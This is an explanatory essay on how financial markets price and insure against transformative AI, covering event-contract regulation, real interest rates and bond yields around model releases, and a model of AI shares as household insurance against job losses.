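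Limiting financial contracts to those with a legitimate use is an old idea. An eighteenth-century British law stopped people from using insurance to gamble by requiring them to have an "insurable interest", a real stake in whatever they insured. According to CERF, Posner and Weyl would have approved insurance on one's own life, but not on a stranger's. Before 2000, the CFTC also applied an "economic purpose" test to new derivatives, which required exchanges to show that a contract had a legitimate use such as hedging. Posner and Weyl want to revive that system with a more precise test. Kalshi, by contrast, now certifies its own AI contracts.

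The monthly contracts on Arena's top model would probably not qualify for approval, because few people lose income when one company overtakes another on a leaderboard. Microsoft would have had an obvious reason to hedge with a contract on OpenAI announcing AGI until April 2026, when the two companies removed the AGI clause from their agreement. The case for approving that contract would be much weaker now.

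Contracts on employment have the best case, since translators, unions and training colleges all have something to insure. But Empiricrafting found too little demand for hedging AI's effects on jobs, so speculators would make most of the early trades, and an agency that counted speculative trades might refuse the contract before the hedgers arrived. Ordinary insurers might not offer this cover either. Posner and Weyl explain that an insurer reduces its risk by covering people whose misfortunes are unrelated, but AI could put many translators out of work at once. The natural seller of these contracts is someone like the owner in the example, who gains when the worker loses.

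Omarova's *From Reaction to Prevention* proposes a similar approval system for derivatives, mainly to protect the stability of the financial system. AI event contracts pose little danger to that stability because buyers and sellers pay in full in advance. The danger would be greater if banks made large bets on AI. Simsek notes that governments often rescue financial firms, so taxpayers could bear part of the losses, and new contracts might then be inefficient even by the ordinary Pareto standard.

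Stout (2012) regards trading driven by disagreement as a market failure. According to Posner and Weyl, she had argued in 1999 that courts should refuse to enforce speculative contracts. That rule would have little effect on Kalshi, which already holds both sides' money when a contract settles. It would affect private wagers more, especially loans that a pessimist has to repay if the world survives.

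Cochrane (2012), in *FDA for financial innovation*, calls Posner and Weyl's plan "a terrible idea", although he accepts that some financial products need regulation. He argues that they chose the wrong institution and overlooked the truly dangerous products. The International Center for Law & Economics' *Potential problems with an FDA model for regulating financial products* adds that officials know less than they think. Massachusetts regulators once banned the sale of Apple's newly listed shares because they thought the price was too high. Officials also get more blame for approving a harmful product than for refusing a useful one. An agency would therefore have good reason to refuse a contract on a serious AI accident, which would look ghoulish, even if its price could give a useful warning.

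A tax or a limit on trades avoids the need to judge each contract, but treats hedgers and gamblers alike. In the worker and owner example, when both think the chance is 50%, the worker would pay up to 62.5 cents for a first Yes contract and the owner would sell for as little as 41.7 cents. When their forecasts are 30% and 70%, the owner would pay up to 62.5 cents and the worker would sell for as little as 41.7 cents. The gap is just under 21 cents in both cases, so a tax of 21 cents per contract would stop both the useful hedge in the first case and the harmful bet in the second.

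A limit on position size also fails to separate the hedge from the bet. The worker needs 40 contracts to hedge and only 37 to bet, so any limit high enough to allow the hedge also allows the bet. To block only the bet, an exchange would have to know that the worker earns less if the milestone is reached, and forbid that worker to buy No.

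## Can stocks and bonds serve as a bet on AI, or as insurance against it?

Few contracts would pay a translator who loses work to AI, but anyone with savings can buy government bonds or shares in AI companies. Stock and bond markets are far larger than the event-contract exchanges, and their prices should depend partly on what investors expect from AI. But the same expectation can raise or lower an asset's price, depending on who gains from AI and who owns the asset.

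### Why AI might raise interest rates

In January 2023 Chow, Halperin and Mazlish argued on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site, that long-term real interest rates (rates after inflation) show whether investors expect transformative AI soon. People who expect to be much richer in ten years have little reason to save now. People who expect AI to kill everyone have little reason to save either. In both cases, borrowers would have to offer more to attract savings, so real rates should rise. The argument rests on a standard formula:

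r = ρ + σg

Here r is the real interest rate and g is the growth rate of people's consumption. Impatience, ρ, includes the yearly chance of dying. The curvature of utility, σ, measures how quickly an extra dollar loses value as someone gets richer. If σ is 1, a dollar is worth 1/1.3 as much to a person once they are 30% richer, so someone who expects to be 30% richer when a loan is repaid will lend a dollar only for about $1.30 back, plus a little for impatience.

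If σ is 1 and ρ is 1%, growth of 2% a year implies a real interest rate of 3%, and growth of 30% implies 31%. A 10% yearly chance of extinction would raise ρ to about 11%, so the rate would be about 13% even with growth of 2%.

The effect is smaller if investors think fast growth is possible but not certain. Suppose they see a 10% chance of 30% growth next year and a 90% chance of 2%. Average growth is 4.8%, which would imply an interest rate of 5.8% if it were certain. The actual rate would be about 5.3%, because lenders give less weight to outcomes in which they are rich.

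Real rates were far below these levels. The US 30-year real rate was below zero in March 2022 and ended that year at 1.6%. In autumn 2021 the British government sold a 50-year inflation-linked bond at −2.4%. In the records that Chow and colleagues used, which go back to 1985 for Britain, real rates never rose above 5%.

They also checked whether the formula fits the past. In the United States, Britain, Australia and Canada, higher real rates tended to precede faster growth, although the observations overlap and many other things were changing. Based on that pattern, a 10-year real rate of 1.6% corresponds to US growth of about 2.6% a year. They found almost no direct evidence on how extinction risk affects interest rates, so they relied on studies of how individuals respond to changes in their life expectancy. When a new AIDS treatment raised life expectancy in Malawi, people saved more.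 People who learn early that they carry the gene for Huntington's disease, which shortens life, are 30 percentage points less likely to finish college.

Chow and colleagues concluded that either transformative AI was unlikely within 30 to 50 years or investors were badly wrong. Someone who thought investors were wrong could borrow at low interest rates and spend the money now, for example on AI safety, or bet that real rates would rise, for example by selling long-term inflation-linked bonds short. A bond that makes a single payment in 30 years loses about a third of its value if its real rate rises from 1.6% to 3%. Chow and colleagues estimated that investors could collectively gain $1 trillion in the US government bond market alone.

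Borrowing works best for someone who can get a rate close to the government's, which few individuals can. A pessimist who can borrow only at high interest rates is in much the same position as one who takes a prepaid bet on extinction.

Interest rates have not reflected the forecasts of explosive growth since then. In the Mercatus Center's *Basil Halperin on Macroeconomic Policy in an Age of Transformative AI* (2026), an interview recorded in March, Halperin was still discussing why Silicon Valley's growth expectations weren't showing up in rates.

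### Bond yields around model releases

A bond's yield is the return a buyer gets by holding the bond until it is repaid, and the yield falls when the bond's price rises. If investors learn about AI's future from new models, and the interest-rate argument is right, yields should rise after impressive releases. Andrews and Farboodi (2025), in *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?*, found that yields fell.

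The July 2026 version of their study covers 30 dates between November 2022 and December 2025 on which Anthropic, Google, OpenAI or xAI released a major model. For each date, they measured how yields on US government bonds changed from 30 trading days before the release to 30 after, then repeated the test with 15 days. More than half of the releases came in 2025, so the periods overlap, and they used a regression to separate the effects. On average, yields fell by more than 0.1 percentage points at some maturities and stayed lower for about six weeks. A fall of 0.1 points would raise the price of a bond with a single payment in 30 years by about 3%.

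To check whether chance could explain this, they drew 5,000 sets of random dates, with the same number in each year, and measured the changes around them. In a second test, they kept the real release dates but shifted the bond data by up to 199 trading days in either direction.

They also separated good news about AI progress from bad. They counted a release as good news if the median Metaculus forecast for the arrival of general AI moved to an earlier date around the time of the release. The table gives the probability of finding changes this large if releases had no effect, adjusted for the number of bonds tested.

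| Releases | Random dates, 15 days each side | Random dates, 30 days each side | Shifted data, 15 days each side | Shifted data, 30 days each side |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 30 | 3.9% | 13.2% | 8.0% | 15.0% |
| 17 with good news | 0.7% | 4.0% | 3.0% | 12.0% |
| 13 with bad news | 97.6% | 74.4% | 100% | 100% |

The evidence is strongest for good news and over the shorter period, since more unrelated events affect yields over 30 days. Most of the fall came in the 10 to 15 days before a release, which could reflect leaks, since some outside experts had early access to models. The result doesn't depend on any one unusual date, such as 14 March 2023, when OpenAI released GPT-4 four days after Silicon Valley Bank collapsed. But when Andrews and Farboodi dropped some combinations of two or three dates, the fall was no longer statistically significant.

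The 13 disappointing releases did not raise yields, possibly because they were not very disappointing. On another Metaculus question, whether AI will match human intelligence before 2040, the probability rose by an average of 0.5 points around those releases and 1.3 points around the other 17.

### What falling yields could mean

An earlier version of the study, *Pricing Transformative AI* (Andrews and Farboodi, 2025), covered releases in 2023 and 2024 and found that bond yields fell by over 0.12 points on average. At the time, Andrews and Farboodi took this to mean that investors had become less hopeful about growth, less worried about extinction, or both. Bond yields alone can't separate these explanations. They also can't distinguish extinction from "bliss", meaning growth so fast that nobody lacks anything, because savings lose their value in both.

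The newer version estimates that, under this interpretation and if σ is 2, the average release lowered either expected growth by 0.049 points a year or the yearly chance of extinction or bliss by 0.098 points. Together, 30 such releases would cut expected growth by 1.47 points, most of an ordinary 2% growth rate. It is hard to believe that three years of better AI models made investors that gloomy.

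Andrews and Farboodi could partly test the extinction explanation by comparing ordinary and inflation-linked government bonds that pay out on the same date. Both would be worthless after extinction, so if only the chance of extinction had changed, the ratio of their prices would have stayed the same. At long maturities, ordinary bonds became more expensive relative to inflation-linked ones, so something else must have changed, perhaps expected inflation.

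A different explanation is that AI's gains may be uneven. Suppose workers buy most of the bonds and expect their own consumption to fall by 2% a year. With ρ at 1% and σ at 1, the formula gives a real rate of −1%, however fast everyone else's consumption grows. Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026) quotes results from a model by the economist Caleb Maresca in which growth rises from 2% to 11% while the interest rate on safe assets falls to nearly zero.

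Chow and colleagues anticipated this objection. They replied that the people who become rich will want to borrow, and that their wealth gives them more influence on interest rates. They also doubted that the economy could grow by 30% a year without most people benefiting. The first reply works only if these people can borrow against wealth they don't yet have, which may be hard for founders who can't sell their shares. The second is less convincing at 11% growth than at 30%.

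An earlier model by the same economist, in *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations* (Maresca, 2025), had the opposite result. It assumes that automation shifts workers' income to whoever controls AI, and that wealthier households control more of it. People therefore compete to build up wealth before AI arrives, and one-year interest rates rise to between 10% and 16%, instead of about 3%. The direction of the effect depends on what the model assumes about who will own AI, which investors can't know yet.

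Caution can also lower rates. Suppose a saver thinks AI is equally likely to raise their consumption by 30% next year or cut it by 20%. Their expected growth is 5%, which would imply a real rate of about 6% if it were certain. But with σ at 1, they will lend at about 0%, because a dollar would be worth much more to them in the bad outcome. Chow and colleagues accept that survivable disasters may lower rates in this way. In Andrews and Farboodi's simple model, greater uncertainty explains little of the fall in yields, but the model leaves out differences between savers.

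Growth may also be too simple a measure. According to Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025), "economic growth" is "not really one thing". If AI mainly creates new products, a dollar saved today might buy something in 2040 that no amount of money can buy now, so people could have good reason to save even if they expected to be richer.

There are two other possible explanations. AI may enrich people who save much of their income, who then buy more bonds. Or faster growth may make the US government more likely to repay its debts. The price of insurance against a US government default mostly didn't change around releases, which is some evidence against the second explanation.

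### Traders who can't wait

Even if AI will eventually raise interest rates, a trader who bets on this now may lose money first. Suppose a fund sells 30-year bonds short at a real rate of 1.6%, and the rate falls to 1.1% before it rises. The bonds gain about 16%, and the fund loses that much. Its clients may withdraw their money before the forecast comes true. Good news about AI could cause this kind of loss if yields keep falling around AI model releases.

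The trade also depends on other investors changing their minds while there is still time to spend the profit. A trader who correctly predicts extinction in 2040 gains nothing if bond prices stay the same until then. So although low rates are some evidence that investors don't expect explosive growth soon, they don't show that well-informed traders have considered the question and bet against it.

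Long-term bonds could suit a worker who wants insurance against AI better than a trader who wants to bet on explosive growth. If AI makes most people poorer, interest rates may fall, which would raise the bonds' value. If it makes everybody richer, the bonds lose value, but the worker needs the money less. The protection is small so far, since a fall of 0.1 percentage points in rates would earn about $600 on $20,000 of 30-year bonds. It could also fail completely if the worker's occupation disappears while the rest of the economy booms and rates rise.

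### Why AI share prices are hard to interpret

Share prices depend on interest rates as well as profits, so high prices for AI shares aren't clear evidence that investors expect rapid progress. Suppose a share pays a fixed fraction of the whole economy's output forever. Its price is about 1 / (r − g) times its yearly dividend, where r is the interest rate and g is the economy's growth rate. If r = ρ + σg, with σ = 2 and ρ = 1%, growth of 2% implies an interest rate of 5% and a price of 33 times dividends. Growth of 10% implies a rate of 21% and a price of only 9 times dividends. AI companies' profits might grow faster than the economy, which would raise their share prices. Share prices are also weak evidence about the risk of extinction, because shareholders wouldn't collect anything afterwards. Andrews and Farboodi found little unusual movement in the S&P 500 or Nvidia's shares around the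 model releases they studied.

Speculators who hope to resell to someone more optimistic can also raise prices. So can households that buy AI shares partly as insurance against losing their income to AI, as in *Hedging the Singularity* (Chen, 2026). Andrew Chen works at the Federal Reserve Board, but AI agents generated most of the paper from his page-and-a-half outline and a set of tests. He chose the best of five drafts, had the agents keep revising it, and corrected some errors by hand.

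In the model, a sudden advance in AI may happen in any year. It makes the economy 50% larger but halves the typical household's share, so the household's consumption falls by 25%. AI companies' share of all dividends rises from 15% to 32%, so their dividends become 3.2 times as large, while other companies' dividends grow by 20%. Founders and early investors own private stakes in AI that the household can't buy, so publicly traded AI shares are the best protection available to it.

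The model uses a σ of 4, which makes an extra dollar worth 3.2 times as much to the household after its consumption has fallen by 25%. An AI share pays the most when the household most needs the money, so the household will pay a high price for it. With no chance of a shock, all shares would trade at about 9.5 times dividends.

| Yearly chance of the shock | AI shares (price / dividend) | Other shares (price / dividend) |
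|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 10.4 | 9.8 |
| 0.5% | 15.5 | 11.1 |
| 1% | 26.5 | 13.3 |
| 1%, with extinction in a fifth of cases | 20.5 | 12.0 |

At a 1% chance, AI shares cost twice as much as others relative to their dividends. An investor who didn't need insurance would pay the same prices only if they expected AI companies' dividends to grow about 3.7 percentage points a year faster than other companies' forever. The same share price could therefore reflect investors' confidence in AI's profits or their fear of losing their jobs.

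Chen chose these numbers to illustrate the effect, not to estimate the real risk. The paper notes that the technology-heavy NASDAQ has risen about 50% more than the S&P 500 since 2015, but optimism or speculation could also explain the difference. Extinction reduces the premium because the shares pay nothing if nobody survives.

### When people who can't insure block AI

The paper also examines what households would do if they could stop AI. In this analysis, a sudden advance can turn out well or badly for the household, but it makes the economy 50% larger either way, unless it causes extinction. The paper's test of whether AI benefits society overall is whether the winners could compensate the losers, even if they never do, and the gain is large enough for that.

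In the numerical example, the yearly chance of an advance is 1%, and the household starts with 70% of all consumption. If humanity survives the advance, there is a 70% chance that the household's consumption more than doubles and a 30% chance that it falls by a quarter. The household chooses to stop AI, even though doing so would permanently lower its consumption by 1%.

This is because the example assumes an extremely risk-averse household, with a σ of 10. At that level, the 70/30 gamble is as bad as losing 14% of its consumption for certain. If the household could buy stakes in private AI companies, its consumption would rise by 50% in both outcomes, and it would let AI go ahead. Chen's paper concludes that calls to slow AI may partly come from people who have no way to insure against its effects.

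The result depends heavily on how much the household dislikes risk. With the σ of 4 that the paper uses for share prices, the household values the same gamble as much as a certain 8.5% rise in consumption, so it doesn't block AI. With the σ of 2 that Andrews and Farboodi use, it would like the gamble even more.

Chen also says in his preface that the general proposition behind the example is wrong as written and correct only if extinction risk is left out. The AI agents that were supposed to find errors missed this one. In this model, extinction counts as better than being alive, because the formula gives every living person a negative utility while the paper gives extinction a utility of zero. The numerical example includes a 5% chance that an advance causes extinction, but leaving that chance out doesn't change the household's choice.

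### Providing the missing insurance

The most direct remedy in Chen's model is wider ownership. If households could buy the private stakes, they would share in AI's gains, and most of the premium on public AI shares would disappear. Stock-market listings like Anthropic's help a little by letting ordinary savers invest. But founders may keep much of their stock, and some of the companies that will replace workers may not exist yet.

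Wider ownership also requires savings. Suppose a worker would lose $300,000 in total, at $15,000 a year for 20 years. If AI shares rose to 3.2 times their previous value when the losses began, the worker would need to have already owned about $136,000 of them to make up the loss. The people who most need insurance don't have that much to invest.

Government transfers don't require people to save or trade. In the model, the government taxes AI owners after a shock and gives the money to the household, but loses some of it to waste and administration, and the share lost rises with the tax rate. If that share is half the tax rate, the paper's formula implies that a 20% tax, which would lose 10% of the money raised, would fully restore the household's consumption after the shock that cut it by a quarter.

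The paper focuses more on a much larger shock, in which the economy becomes ten times as large but the household's consumption halves. A 30% tax would then leave the household with 3.5 times its original consumption, even if the government wasted 27% of the money. Such growth may make redistribution easier, but a moderate tax could also work without it, as in the first example.

The harder problem is that people have to believe the promise before AI arrives. A household that expects AI owners to avoid the tax, or to persuade a later government to repeal it, would still have a reason to block AI. The tax also helps only if the government can collect it from the owners, who may live in other countries.

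Contracts on employment by occupation would help with smaller losses that might not trigger a national transfer. The official statistics that Empiricrafting would use also cover individual US states, metropolitan areas and industries. A translator could therefore buy a contract that tracks their job market more closely than an AI share does. It would pay out if enough translators lost work, even if the company responsible was privately held or foreign.

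But sellers have to put up the money for the payouts. Suppose an occupation has 50,000 workers and each wants $15,000 if employment falls below a stated level. If the contracts cost 20 cents per dollar of cover, each worker pays $3,000 and sellers have to set aside the other $12,000, or $600 million in total. AI companies and their shareholders could provide that money, but a company that only sponsored the market would be paying people to trade without funding the payouts. Even with enough sellers, workers who disagree strongly with the market might use the contracts to bet rather than to insure themselves.

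A translator could still lose their job and receive no payout if total employment in the occupation stayed above the level in the contract. A one-year contract would tie up less money than a five-year one, but the translator would have to buy a new one every year. The price would probably rise as AI got better at translating.
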